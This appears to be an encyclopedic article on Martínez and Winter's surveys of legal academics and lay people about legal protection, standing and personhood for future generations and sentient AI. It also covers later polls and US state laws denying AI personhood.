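# Martínez and Winter's surveys on the legal protection of future generations and sentient AI

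## Who ran the surveys, and how they ask about law

Between 2021 and 2025 the legal scholars Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter published three surveys on how far the law protects future generations and how far it should. They surveyed legal academics, then US adults, then lay people in ten countries. The first two surveys also covered sentient AI, meaning AI able to feel pleasure and pain, and told respondents to assume that such AI exists. Support for protecting future generations was broad. US respondents wanted about twice as much protection for sentient AI as they thought it had, but only about a third endorsed personhood or a right to sue. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Martínez and Winter concluded that lay people are by and large not in favour of protecting sentient AI.

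Martínez and Winter met at Harvard Law School, where they and a few colleagues started the Legal Priorities Project, now the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), to work out which legal research would do the most good. LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* dates the organisation's roots to 2019. The EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives 2020 as the founding year and traces the idea to an effective altruism group at the law school two years earlier. The Project's stated mission was to reduce existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or a disaster as permanent) and to help future generations flourish, so the two authors had a stake in the view whose popularity they later measured. After looking into subjects from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, the founders decided that AI was the most important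 legal challenge of the time and that too few lawyers were studying it rigorously. They dropped the other subjects and renamed the organisation some time after May 2023, when its EA Forum posts show that it was still issuing its annual report under the old name. Winter, now at Cambridge, directs the institute, and Martínez is at the University of Chicago.

### Longtermism, standing and personhood

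Longtermism is the view that making the long-term future go well is a key moral priority (the weak form) or the key one (the strong form). When a government decides how deep to bury nuclear waste that will stay dangerous for ten thousand years, a weak longtermist wants it to treat the safety of people in the year 7000 as one of its most serious concerns, alongside, say, the health of its present citizens. A strong longtermist thinks the safety of those future people matters more than anything else at stake in the decision.

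In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill argue from the premises that the future is, in expectation, vast and that all consequences matter equally. If so, even a small improvement in humanity's long-run prospects outweighs a great deal of good done now. One of their replies to the obvious objection that nobody can predictably affect such a distant future is that people today can at least lower the risk of premature extinction. Barrett and Schmidt (2022) defend a weaker claim in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*. They argue that the standard case for longtermism holds up better for institutions than for individual action, which makes law a natural place to apply it.

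In *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022), a post on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, Martínez and Winter define legal longtermism as a family of views united by the claim that the far future ought to have the protection of law and legal institutions. This definition covers both someone who wants a constitution to reserve one per cent of national income for guarding against existential risks and someone who would give the far future very little protection. Their later wording varies. *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025), which reports the ten-country survey, describes law as "concerned with" a good long-term future, which is even vaguer. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (2023), Martínez and Winter state the core principle as the claim that present law falls well short of both what it could and what it should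 do for the long-term future. This is much stronger, since it adds judgements about present law and about what law can achieve. A respondent could accept the 2022 definition and reject the 2023 one, so it matters which of them a survey is supposed to support.

All three surveys ask about standing, and the two surveys of lay people also ask about legal personhood. Standing is a party's right to bring a claim before a court. If a factory poisons a river, a farmer whose well is contaminated can sue, but someone far away who only read about it usually cannot. Legal personhood is the status by which the law treats something as a holder of powers, rights or duties. Human beings have it, and so do companies, even though nobody thinks companies have feelings. A company can own a building, sign a lease and owe damages in its own name. Legal personhood does not guarantee standing in a given dispute.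 For example, a company normally has no standing to sue over a broken contract between two strangers.

### Putting legal philosophy to a survey

Legal philosophers have long tested their accounts of concepts like these against imagined cases. They propose a definition, think of an awkward example and ask whether the definition still seems right. Experimental jurisprudence addresses the same sort of question with surveys and experiments, so that philosophers do not have to guess whether other people share their intuitions.

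Tobia, in *Experimental Jurisprudence*, illustrates this with a study by Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde, who asked whether people's judgements of intent depend on how bad the outcome is. Their participants, who were professional judges, read about a mayor who builds a highway to improve traffic, knows that it will harm the environment and declares that he does not care. The construction will disturb some animals in one version of the story and kill them in the other. The researchers randomly assigned each judge to one version and asked whether the mayor harmed the environment intentionally. Judges who read the severe version agreed more strongly that he had, although his state of mind was identical in both. The ordinary concept of intention may be sensitive to severity, or the bad outcome may have biased the judges. Further experiments could help to distinguish between these explanations.

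In their basic questions, Martínez and Winter ask people directly what the law does and what it should do, rather than varying a story to see how the answers change. Tobia still counts such work as experimental jurisprudence, on the view that the field needs empirical data but does not strictly need experiments. However, an opinion survey records a judgement without showing what caused it, whereas the highway study isolates one cause.

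Martínez and Winter call their branch of the field "experimental longtermist jurisprudence", meaning experimental jurisprudence about the legal protection of future generations. They named it in a chapter of the same title in *Advances in Experimental Philosophy of Law*, edited by Prochownik and Magen (2023). The chapter starts from their view that future people matter a great deal but legal systems give them almost no protection. They find this neglect in all three branches of government.

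Future people have no representation in the legislature because they can't vote. They also have no lobby, as Winter pointed out in a 2021 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project*. Winter took this as a reason to look more closely at the courts, which in liberal democracies protect people whom elections leave out, but called the matter an ongoing question.

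In court, however, standing is an obstacle. In the United States, a claimant must have suffered harm or face immediate danger, and people who do not exist yet can show neither. Other countries have other tests, but none explicitly allows future generations to sue, according to Harris, who summarized the academics' survey.

In the executive, the trouble lies in cost-benefit analysis, the method by which US regulators weigh a rule's benefits against its costs. Regulators discount benefits that arrive later. At a yearly discount rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years counts today as

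B ÷ (1 + r)^t

At an annual discount rate of 3 per cent, a benefit of $1 million counts as about $52,000 if it comes in a hundred years and 38 cents if it comes in five hundred. Some discounting has an uncontroversial rationale, since money invested today grows, but Harris notes that most philosophers think it unjustified to discount the interests of future people this way.

The chapter sets out three research programmes to help determine where the mismatch comes from, whether it is justified, and what anyone might do about it if it is not. It also discusses the normative implications of each.

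An opinion survey could help with the first question. If people want little protection for the future, the law may simply reflect their wishes, but if they want far more than they believe exists, something else must explain the current law. In a post on Verfassungsblog, Martínez and Winter suggest some psychological explanations. People overvalue immediate rewards (present bias), and their concern for a problem doesn't grow in proportion to its size (scope insensitivity). They also give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind, which an unprecedented catastrophe does not. Legislators and judges have these weaknesses too, so Martínez and Winter propose that future research look for ways to design laws around them. It is harder for a survey to settle whether the mismatch is justified, because that depends partly on how much public opinion should influence law.

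### The paired questions

In the 2021 surveys of academics and of US adults, respondents first rate how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of each group on a list (perceived protection). They then rate how much it *should* protect each group (desired protection). Both ratings run from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("as much as possible"), and welfare covers a group's "rights, interests, and/or well-being".

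The list in the US survey has nine entries: people inside the country's jurisdiction, people outside it, corporations, unions, non-human animals, the environment, sentient AI, people not yet born who will live within the next 100 years (near-future people), and people who will live only after that (far-future people). The academics' survey uses finer time divisions: people alive now, and those living up to 25 years, 25 to 100 years, and more than 100 years from now.

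Most lay people know little about how the law treats, say, unions, but Martínez and Winter used the first rating as a baseline for interpreting the second, not to establish what the law does. A baseline is sensible because the scale has no unit. One person's 60 may be another's 80, and protecting a river "as much as possible" may not mean the same thing as protecting a corporation as much as possible. Comparing two ratings that the same person gave to the same group reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A respondent who wrongly believes that the law ignores a group will appear to want a large reform even if the law already does what the respondent wants.

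### From "reject" to "accept"

Martínez and Winter used a different scale for standing and, in the US survey, for personhood. Respondents could choose "reject", "lean against", "lean towards" or "accept" for each group. They could also pick one of several "other" answers: that there is no fact of the matter, that they know too little, that it depends, that the question is unclear, or just "other".

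The US survey's questions set a low threshold for agreement. On personhood, it asked which categories include "at least some 'persons'", insofar as the law should protect persons. On standing, it asked which groups should be able to sue, if only in some possible cases. A respondent who would let one sentient machine sue in one extraordinary case could therefore answer "accept". The survey of academics instead asked whether existing law provides a reasonable basis for granting standing. A lawyer could say yes while thinking the result a bad idea. Percentages from the two surveys therefore can't be used to check each other directly.

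Martínez and Winter score the answers in both surveys by an endorsement rate:

endorsement rate = ("lean towards" + "accept") ÷ all responses

The denominator includes the "other" answers, so each one lowers the endorsement rate as much as a rejection does. Suppose 200 people answer a question about some group. Fifty accept, 40 lean towards, 30 lean against, 40 reject and 40 choose one of the "other" options. The endorsement rate is 90 out of 200, or 45 per cent. Counting only the 160 people who took a side would raise it to 56 per cent, a majority. Both methods are valid, but a rate of 45 per cent does not mean that 55 per cent were opposed. This matters especially for sentient AI, where "insufficient knowledge" is a reasonable answer.

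### Gap and ratio

There are two ways to compare what people want for a group with what they think it has:

protection gap = desired protection − perceived protection

protection ratio = desired protection ÷ perceived protection

Which group the law neglects most can depend on whether neglect is measured by the gap between desired and present protection or by the ratio of the two. Imagine that respondents put the present protection of beekeepers at 10 and would like it to be 30, while for tenants the figures are 50 and 85. Tenants are more neglected when measured by the gap (35 versus 20), but beekeepers are more neglected when measured by the ratio (3 versus 1.7).

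The ratio tends to be larger for groups that start near the bottom, because it divides by a small number. The gap has a ceiling, since a group already at 50 can gain at most another 50 points. The ratio also depends on how responses are averaged. If one respondent rates a group's protection at 5 and wants 50, and another rates it at 50 and wants it left there, their individual ratios are 10 and 1, with a mean of 5.5, but dividing the average desired rating by the average perceived one gives about 1.8. The ratio is undefined for a respondent who answers 0 to the first question.

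The distinction between a ratio and a difference matters because Martínez and Winter don't always keep the two apart. In the US paper, they test a ratio but describe the result as a difference in the discussion. Their Verfassungsblog post ranks groups by a "gap" without giving a formula. Any statement that one group has the largest gap therefore needs checking against both measures.

The ten-country survey again covers legal protection, personhood and standing, and adds lawmaking scenarios in which respondents weigh the interests of future people against those of people alive now.

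| | Legal academics | US adults | Ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published | August 2021 | November 2021 | May 2025 |
| Respondents | 516 legal academics | 1,061 adults | 2,938 lay people |
| Countries | English-speaking and common-law universities around the world | United States | Australia, Canada, Chile, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, United Kingdom, United States |
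| Groups asked about | People now and in three future periods; other groups, including people outside the jurisdiction, animals, the environment and sentient AI | The nine groups listed above | Near-future and far-future people, with present people as the comparison |
| Place of publication | Legal Priorities Project working paper | *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* | *The Cambridge Handbook of Experimental Jurisprudence* |

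## What 516 legal academics answered

Martínez and Winter's first survey, *Protecting Future Generations* (2021), drew responses from 516 legal academics at leading English-speaking and common-law universities around the world. Harris reports that 88.6 per cent were professors and 80.4 per cent were at least somewhat liberal. Most came from Europe, Oceania and the Americas. About 48 (9.3 per cent) came from Asia and about 27 (5.2 per cent) from Africa.

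Academics who already care about future generations have more reason to fill in such a survey, so the response rate matters. Neither Harris's summary nor Martínez and Winter's Verfassungsblog post gives one. For comparison, Martínez and Tobia (2023) emailed 3,246 professors at fifty US law schools for *What Do Law Professors Believe About Law and the Legal Academy?*, and 17.1 per cent took part. If Martínez and Winter had a similar rate, about five in six of the people they invited didn't take part, perhaps because the subject didn't interest them.

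The liberal lean is probably not peculiar to this sample. About 81 per cent of the respondents Martínez and Tobia recruited at the top twenty US law schools were also at least somewhat liberal. Martínez and Winter found the same broad pattern of answers among liberal and conservative academics, and across gender, age, country of origin and legal training. However, at most about a hundred of the 516 were centrist or conservative, so they could easily have missed a moderate political difference. Harris adds that respondents in Asia answered some questions differently.

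### How much protection, and for whom

The academics thought the law protects people less the later they live. They also wanted somewhat less protection for later people, but this decline was much smaller than the one they perceived, so the gap between desired and perceived protection widened with each later period. For people living more than 100 years from now, desired protection was more than three times perceived protection and about equal to the protection the academics thought people alive today already have.

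Together, these two results imply that the academics believed the law gives people living more than a century from now about a third of the protection it gives people alive today. They wanted to raise that protection to about the level they believed people today have, but they also wanted more protection for people today, so some inequality would remain. In the Hear This Idea interview, Winter described the remaining inequality as a discount rate above zero, though much lower than the one the academics attribute to existing law.

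These answers don't show that legal academics are longtermists. Respondents could rate every group highly without choosing between them, so the ratings don't show whom they would favour when the interests of two groups conflict. Someone who gives present people 90 and far-future people 70 might still side with present people every time.

Martínez and Winter also report that the gap was larger for far-future people than for any other group, including animals, the environment and people outside the jurisdiction. They call it "significantly higher" for the far future than for the near future, but only "higher" than for the other groups, so the comparisons with animals and the environment may be less certain.

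### Who could sue

The academics then judged whether existing law offers a reasonable basis for granting each group standing. A review of the survey published by the Environmental Law Institute, a US research organisation, gives these endorsement rates:

| Group | Reasonable basis for standing |
|---|---|
| People inside the jurisdiction | 99% |
| People outside the jurisdiction | 90% |
| The environment | 74% |
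| People living up to 100 years from now | 68% |
| Non-human animals | 59% |
| People living more than 100 years from now | 51% |

For sentient AI, the rate was just over a third, as Martínez and Winter later noted.

The 51 per cent figure for far-future people is too close to half to establish a majority. Even if the 516 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The percentages also pool answers from countries with very different rules, so they don't estimate how a court in any particular country would rule. According to the Environmental Law Institute's review, standing is a central issue in US climate litigation but less of a barrier in developing countries.

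The review nevertheless reads too much into the results by taking them as a reason to expect that lawsuits on behalf of future generations, the environment and animals will increasingly succeed. Lawyers often find a reasonable basis for both sides of a dispute, and Harris points out that the arguments against standing may be as strong as those for it. Even a claimant with standing can lose for other reasons. Koistinen (2025), in *Litigating for the Future*, discusses a case that failed on separation-of-powers grounds, which courts invoke when they think a decision belongs to another branch of government.

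### Have future generations ever had standing?

Martínez and Winter wrote in 2021 that no court had yet granted future generations standing. But according to the Environmental Law Institute's review, a handful of courts have done so, for example in *Minors Oposa* in the Philippines and *Rabab Ali v. Pakistan*. The review also cites *Trillium* (Chile, 1997) and *Urgenda* (Netherlands, 2015) as cases that some people read the same way.

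In *Minors Oposa* (1993), a group of children, acting through their parents, sued to make the Philippine government cancel logging licences. The country's Supreme Court held that they could sue for themselves, others of their generation and future generations. In *Rabab Ali* (2016), a seven-year-old girl sued the federal and Sindh provincial governments in Pakistan's Supreme Court over climate change.

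People can disagree about whether these cases gave future generations standing, because both had living claimants. On a narrow definition, a court grants future generations standing only if someone could sue on their behalf even when no living person had a claim. Neither court had to allow that, because the children had interests of their own. On a broader definition, a court grants future generations standing if it lets a living claimant represent them too, as the court in *Minors Oposa* plainly did. Martínez and Winter's statement holds only on the narrow definition. They evidently know of both cases, since they list them in the references of *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations*.

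The distinction matters increasingly in practice. In *Children and Future Generations Rights before the Courts*, Nolan (2024) reports a sharp increase in environmental cases about the constitutional rights of children and future generations, and calls the definition of these groups a "vexed question". A child born today may live into the next century, so a lawsuit about that child's own future can cover most of the next 100 years, but not the people who come later. Only 51 per cent of the academics saw a basis for standing for those people.

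It is also unclear how much future people gain when a court recognizes them. The legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan called *Minors Oposa* a "Pyrrhic victory" in the title of a 2003 article. In *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"*, Pinto e Netto argues that lawyers have not sufficiently examined what a vague notion of such rights would mean for standing, remedies and institutional responsibilities.

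### Can the law reach that far?

More legal protection would be futile if the law couldn't predictably affect the distant future. Martínez and Winter therefore asked whether predictable, feasible legal mechanisms exist for influencing the world at least 100 years from now, and at least 1,000 years from now. Including those who agreed only "somewhat", 74.5 per cent of the academics agreed for 100 years and 40.9 per cent for 1,000 years. Even for 1,000 years, more agreed than disagreed.

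Martínez and Winter find this striking because philosophers have doubted such influence, arguing that people may be unable to predict the distant effects of their actions and that those effects may fade over time. Legal history offers evidence on both sides. Harris mentions that Roman law still shapes many civil law systems, but that constitutions have lasted only about 17 years on average.

About 73 per cent also agreed that legal methods are *among the most* predictable and feasible ways to influence the long-term future. This is harder to judge, because it requires comparing law with technology, education and everything else that might shape the next century, and legal academics have special knowledge only of law.

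The academics answered the same question about eight areas of law:

| Share who agreed that mechanisms exist | 100+ years | 1,000+ years |
|---|---|---|
| Law in general | 74.5% | 40.9% |
| Environmental law | 86% | 55% |
| International law | 77% | 47% |
| Property law | 78% | 44% |
| Constitutional law | 82% | 43% |
| Administrative law | 72% | 37% |
| Tort law (civil liability) | 73% | 33% |
| Contract law | 64% | 33% |
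| Criminal law | 63% | 32% |

They also considered particular problems over the 100-year horizon. Climate change came first at 84 per cent, followed by animal welfare (78), space governance and global poverty (both 74), nuclear war (66), synthetic biology (65) and AI (56). Winter suggested that climate change scored well because people know more about how to limit it than about, for example, how to make advanced AI pursue the goals its designers intend. The AI figure also predates the release of ChatGPT by more than a year.

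Finally, Martínez and Winter asked about five constitutional mechanisms:

- protecting future generations from discrimination
- spending 1 per cent of GDP on guarding against existential risks
- giving future generations explicit standing
- creating a commission to oversee their protection
- making the protection of the future an explicit goal of the state

The academics rated the spending rule and explicit standing highest, though Harris notes the differences were small. There is some reason to doubt the spending rule in practice. In the Hear This Idea interview, Winter cited research by his colleagues Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler, who found that Nigeria and South Sudan had written funds for future generations into their constitutions but never created them. Winter thought the strongest protection in practice came from constitutions that extend environmental rights to future people,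 such as Germany's and Brazil's. He guessed that tying the rights of future people to those of living people might be the best strategy.

### An inconsistency in the answers

Eighty-six per cent agreed that environmental law can predictably influence the world a century from now, but 74.5 per cent agreed that law in general can. Environmental law is part of the law, so anyone who accepts the first claim should also accept the second. If the same 516 people answered both questions, at least 11.5 per cent of them, or about 59 people, contradicted themselves. For the 1,000-year horizon, the figures are 55 and 40.9 per cent, which raises the minimum to about 73 people. Constitutional, property and international law also scored higher than law in general over both horizons.

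Winter called this one of the funniest results of the survey. He and Martínez speculated that it had to do with the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a combination of claims likelier than one of those claims alone. In a 1983 demonstration by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people gave a higher probability to an earthquake in California that causes a deadly flood than others gave to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Adding the earthquake makes the flood easier to imagine, even though it can only make the event less likely. Similarly, "environmental law can influence the distant future" may be easier to imagine than the same claim about "law" because it brings to mind something specific, such as a ban on a pollutant.

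If this explanation is right, the detail probably inflated the figures for the specific areas. Harris instead takes the 1,000-year answers to suggest that the academics underestimated the law when the question was abstract. The inconsistency alone doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

Missing answers could explain part of the discrepancy, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Fewer people answered some of the questions, so the percentages may describe different groups. Suppose all 516 answered the general question and about 384 agreed. If those 384 also agreed about environmental law, they would make up 86 per cent of the respondents to that question only if about 447 people answered it. Some 70 people would have had to skip it, all from the 132 or so who had not agreed with the general claim. The 1,000-year figures would require about a quarter of the whole sample to drop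 out in the same selective way.

The answers are hard to treat as expert forecasts. The percentages are shares of people who agreed, not probabilities. If every academic thought that legal mechanisms were slightly more likely than not to work, all of them might "somewhat" agree, and the result would be 100 per cent. Given the inconsistency, agreement may also shift by more than ten points when a question names an area of law. The order of the eight areas is perhaps more reliable, because the questions about them were equally specific, but environmental law may have come first partly because its long-term aims are so familiar.

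Martínez and Winter acknowledge that the conjunction fallacy and the availability heuristic are reasons to doubt legal scholars' estimates of the law's long-term impact. They propose that future research survey forecasters, who have more general expertise in prediction. *Defining Future Generations* reports a survey of 65 futures scholars and foresight experts, but it was about how to define future generations, not whether the law can help them. Forecasters might well give more consistent answers than legal academics, but their track records usually come from questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting a law's effects a thousand years ahead.

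## What US adults answered about sentient AI and eight other groups

For their second survey, published in November 2021, Martínez and Winter questioned the general public instead of legal academics. They recruited 1,069 US adults through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, using its "representative sample" option. Such a sample resembles the population in a few respects, such as age and sex, but includes only people who have chosen to take online surveys for money. Eight people failed an attention check (a simple multiplication problem), which left 1,061.

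Respondents first rated the current and desired protection of all nine groups, then answered the personhood and standing questions on a later screen. The list described sentient AI as "capable of feeling pleasure and pain, assuming its existence".

The ratings below are averages on the 0–100 scale, and the percentages are endorsement rates.

| Group | Perceived protection | Desired protection | Personhood | Standing |
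|---|---|---|---|---|
| People inside the jurisdiction | 61.9 | 93.7 | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| The environment | 40.4 | 84.8 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Non-human animals | 40.8 | 73.0 | 48.1% | 47.7% |
| Near-future people | 34.4 | 70.0 | 64.1% | 43.8% |
| People outside the jurisdiction | 38.6 | 67.8 | 80.2% | 71.3% |
| Unions | 50.2 | 67.7 | 74.6% | 82.2% |
| Far-future people | 24.9 | 63.0 | 61.8% | 41.4% |
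| Sentient AI | 23.8 | 50.0 | 33.4% | 34.9% |
| Corporations | 79.7 | 48.1 | 54.0% | 66.7% |

Respondents wanted about twice as much protection for sentient AI as they thought it had (50.0 versus 23.8). Only corporations had a lower desired rating, and the difference was small. The questions about legal personhood and standing asked only about some sentient AI and some possible cases, yet only about a third of respondents endorsed personhood and about a third endorsed standing. These were the lowest rates for any group.

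Respondents disagreed widely about how much protection sentient AI should have. The average answer was 50, and the confidence interval that Martínez and Winter report for it, 48.2 to 51.9, implies a standard deviation of about 31 points. Numbers picked at random between 0 and 100 would have a standard deviation of about 29. Many people must therefore have wanted very little protection for sentient AI and many others a great deal, so the average doesn't show that the typical respondent wanted a moderate amount. Opinions about far-future people were just as divided, whereas the standard deviation for people inside the jurisdiction was only about 13.

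### Future people and the right to sue

Support for giving future people standing also fell short of a majority, at 43.8 per cent for near-future people and 41.4 per cent for far-future people. This is surprising, because more than 60 per cent endorsed personhood for each group and the desired protection ratings were fairly high. Perhaps respondents were thinking that someone who does not exist yet can't hire a lawyer, and the question did not mention that a guardian might sue on that person's behalf. The respondents who did not endorse standing include those who answered "other", so the figures don't show that a majority opposed it.

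The pattern is reversed for corporations. 66.7 per cent of respondents would let them sue, but only 54.0 per cent said that they include some persons. US law has treated corporations as persons since the nineteenth century, so many respondents were probably using "person" in its everyday sense. They evidently didn't think that something has to be a person to sue.

### Is sentient AI more neglected than the environment?

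The averages in the table give the following protection gaps (desired minus perceived) and protection ratios (desired divided by perceived), calculated before rounding:

| Group | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 44.4 | 2.10 |
| Far-future people | 38.2 | 2.53 |
| Near-future people | 35.6 | 2.03 |
| Non-human animals | 32.3 | 1.79 |
| People inside the jurisdiction | 31.8 | 1.51 |
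| People outside the jurisdiction | 29.2 | 1.76 |
| Sentient AI | 26.2 | 2.10 |
| Unions | 17.6 | 1.35 |
| Corporations | −31.7 | 0.60 |

Sentient AI ties with the environment for second place by ratio, behind far-future people. It ranks seventh of the nine groups by gap, with the environment first.

Martínez and Winter write that the difference between desired and perceived protection was higher for sentient AI than for "virtually any other group". For those who think lay attitudes should inform the law, they say, this would imply reforms that raise the protection of sentient AI well beyond its current level. The claim about differences is wrong, since six groups had a larger difference. Martínez and Winter had tested the ratio of desired to perceived protection, on which sentient AI scored significantly higher than every group except far-future people, from whom it did not differ significantly.

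Sentient AI and the environment differ on that test, although the ratios of their averages are equal. This is probably because Martínez and Winter calculated a ratio for each respondent and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to people who think a group has almost no protection now. Their paper doesn't explain the calculation, or how they handled respondents who rated present protection at 0, for whom no ratio exists.

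Their Verfassungsblog post, which summarizes both 2021 surveys, has a similar problem. It describes the gap as larger for far-future people than for any other group, including the environment and AI. For US adults, this is wrong if "gap" means a difference, because the difference was larger for the environment (44.4) than for far-future people (38.2). If it means a ratio, far-future people come first, but their lead over sentient AI was not significant in the published test.

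Both measures also depend on what respondents believed about present law, and those beliefs were probably wrong for sentient AI. Martínez and Winter note that legal systems by and large give AI no protection, so the right answer to the first question was arguably close to 0, not 24. If respondents had answered 0 and still wanted 50, sentient AI would have had the largest gap in the table. The desired ratings are more informative here, and sentient AI ranked second to last on them.

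### Liberals and conservatives

Martínez and Winter placed respondents on a seven-point political scale, from −3 for strongly conservative to 3 for strongly liberal. Liberals wanted significantly more protection for sentient AI than conservatives did, but the size of the difference is unclear because the coefficient in the paper, 47.92, can hardly be the effect of politics. If each step on the political scale added 47.92 points, strong liberals would be about 288 points above strong conservatives on a 100-point rating scale. The coefficient is also 43 times its standard error, which would give a p-value far smaller than the reported one of about 0.000015. Judging from the printed numbers, 47.92 is probably the regression's intercept, which is the predicted rating for a centrist and would naturally be close to the overall average of 50. If so, the p-value may still belong to the effect of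 politics, so the direction of the difference is credible.

Liberals were modestly more likely than conservatives to endorse personhood for sentient AI. The odds of endorsing it rose by a factor of about 1.1 with each step towards the liberal end of the political scale. At that rate, if a third of centrists endorsed it, about 40 per cent of strong liberals and 27 per cent of strong conservatives would do so.

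Answers about standing did not differ significantly by politics. Martínez and Winter suggest that judgements about who may sue depend less on empathy than judgements about personhood or protection do. This is possible, but their results are weak evidence for it. A significant effect on one question and a non-significant effect on another may differ only by chance, and they report no direct comparison of the two.

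### Lay people and legal academics

Just over a third of the legal academics in the first survey saw a reasonable basis in existing law for granting standing to sentient AI, assuming such AI exists. Almost the same share of US adults, 34.9 per cent, thought it should be able to sue. Martínez and Winter take the match to suggest that lay intuitions about whether AI should be able to sue align well with whether the law allows it to.

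However, the academics were judging what existing law allows, and the public what it should allow. The match on AI may well be a coincidence, since the academics' rate was 8 to 24 points higher for every other group that can be compared. The biggest difference was for near-future people (68 versus 44 per cent).

On general protection, the two surveys agree more clearly. The academics also wanted less for sentient AI than for animals or the environment.

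In Martínez and Tobia's separate survey of US law professors, just over 6 per cent counted some "artificially intelligent beings" as persons under the law, compared with 33.4 per cent of the public for sentient AI. Martínez and Winter think it more likely that lawyers and lay people understand personhood differently than that the wording of the surveys produced the gap, because the wording was almost identical and the rates for other groups also differed strongly. The lay answers about corporations support this, since hardly any lawyer would deny that a corporation is a legal person. But the phrase "artificially intelligent beings" doesn't mention feeling, so the professors may also have had a less sympathetic kind of AI in mind.

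### Is being able to suffer enough?

Some philosophers hold that anything able to feel pleasure and pain deserves moral consideration. If they are right, and the law should protect whatever deserves moral consideration, then it should protect sentient AI. Martínez and Winter conclude from the low endorsement rates that lay people do not consider sentience sufficient for legal rights.

One reason for doubt is that respondents may not have accepted the premise that AI can feel, which the survey stated in a few words within a list of nine groups. Someone who found the idea absurd, or who pictured an ordinary computer, might have rejected personhood without forming a view about what a suffering machine is owed. Others may have answered that they knew too little, which also lowers the endorsement rate.

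The answers about animals are better evidence, because most people already believe that a dog can feel pain. But fewer than half of respondents endorsed personhood or standing for non-human animals. This supports the conclusion for those two statuses, but not for legal rights in general. Laws against cruelty protect animals without making them persons, and respondents wanted animals to have a lot of protection (73.0). Martínez and Winter allow that people might give sentient AI more specific rights, and propose that future research look for them.

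The 2021 survey did not ask about AI that cannot feel, so it could not measure how much sentience matters. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, with 825 US adults also recruited through Prolific. They asked about AI with "subjective experience", meaning that it can perceive and feel from a point of view of its own, and defined welfare as Martínez and Winter had. Forty-three per cent agreed that society should protect the welfare of such AI for its own sake, about twice the 22 per cent for AI without subjective experience. Agreement was far higher for animals and the environment, at 91 per cent each.

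If sentience isn't enough for legal personhood, people may also look for other qualities. Some scholars whom Martínez and Winter cite would base personhood on autonomy and the capacity to act, and others on participation in social life. The first criterion fits the high rates for unions but not those for the environment, since a river cannot act on its own behalf. In the survey, 54.0 per cent of respondents endorsed personhood for at least part of the environment, and 60.5 per cent would let it sue. Lay people may not apply any single criterion.

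### Polls since 2021

The survey predates ChatGPT by a year, so opinion could have changed a lot since. In the 2023 wave of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a nationally representative US poll, 38 per cent of adults supported legal rights for sentient AI. That is slightly higher than Martínez and Winter's figures, but support may not have risen, because "legal rights" could mean much less than personhood or a right to sue. Pauketat (2026) reports in *2025 End of Year Summary* that moral concern for AI increased significantly within AIMS between 2021 and 2023. AIMS ran again in 2025, but the summary doesn't give a newer figure for legal rights.

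Dreksler and colleagues found much the same pattern as Martínez and Winter in a May 2024 survey. Asked to suppose they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience, 48 per cent of respondents agreed that it should have legal protection from harm and mistreatment, and 28 per cent disagreed. Support was lower for giving it some civil and political rights, with 36 per cent agreeing and 48 per cent disagreeing. The gap was wider in a separate sample of AI researchers, of whom 57 per cent favoured legal protection and 29 per cent favoured civil and political rights.

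In Verasight's September 2025 poll, *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights*, 38 per cent of respondents thought some very advanced AIs should have limited rights, and another 8 per cent thought advanced AIs should eventually have rights similar to humans'. Thirty-four per cent opposed legal rights for any AI, however capable, and 20 per cent were unsure. The sample was only 353 people, all of whom had used AI for mental-health or emotional support and may feel warmer towards it than other Americans do. The question was also about how advanced the AI is, not whether it can feel.

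### State laws against AI personhood

Several US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Tennessee's Senate passed one by 26 to 6 and its House by 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) lists it among the bills Governor Bill Lee signed in April, but The Regulatory Review still described it as pending in June.

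These laws matter because states have broad discretion over which entities to recognize as legal persons. Courts are unlikely to expand legal personhood on their own. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites a 2021 survey of US court decisions that found little support among judges for doing so.

The legislators were mostly voting on who is liable when AI causes harm, so their lopsided votes don't show that they are far more hostile to sentient AI than the public, a third of whom endorsed personhood. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI. If a self-driving car were a legal person, for example, someone it injured might be unable to hold the manufacturer liable. A person could share this worry and still want the law to protect AI that can suffer.

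Some bills go further and would declare AI nonsentient, as the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would, and the Missouri House's *HB 1769* would do so for all purposes under state law. A law that only denies personhood leaves room for protections like those for animals, which Judge Katherine Forrest has suggested as one possible response to evidence of sentience in AI. Such a law is compatible with the answers of respondents who wanted more protection for sentient AI but not personhood. A law that declares all AI nonsentient would remove the most obvious reason for protecting it, whatever scientists later discover. The Regulatory Review notes that none of the laws and bills expires or provides for a scientific review, and suggests requiring legislatures to reauthorize them after ten years.

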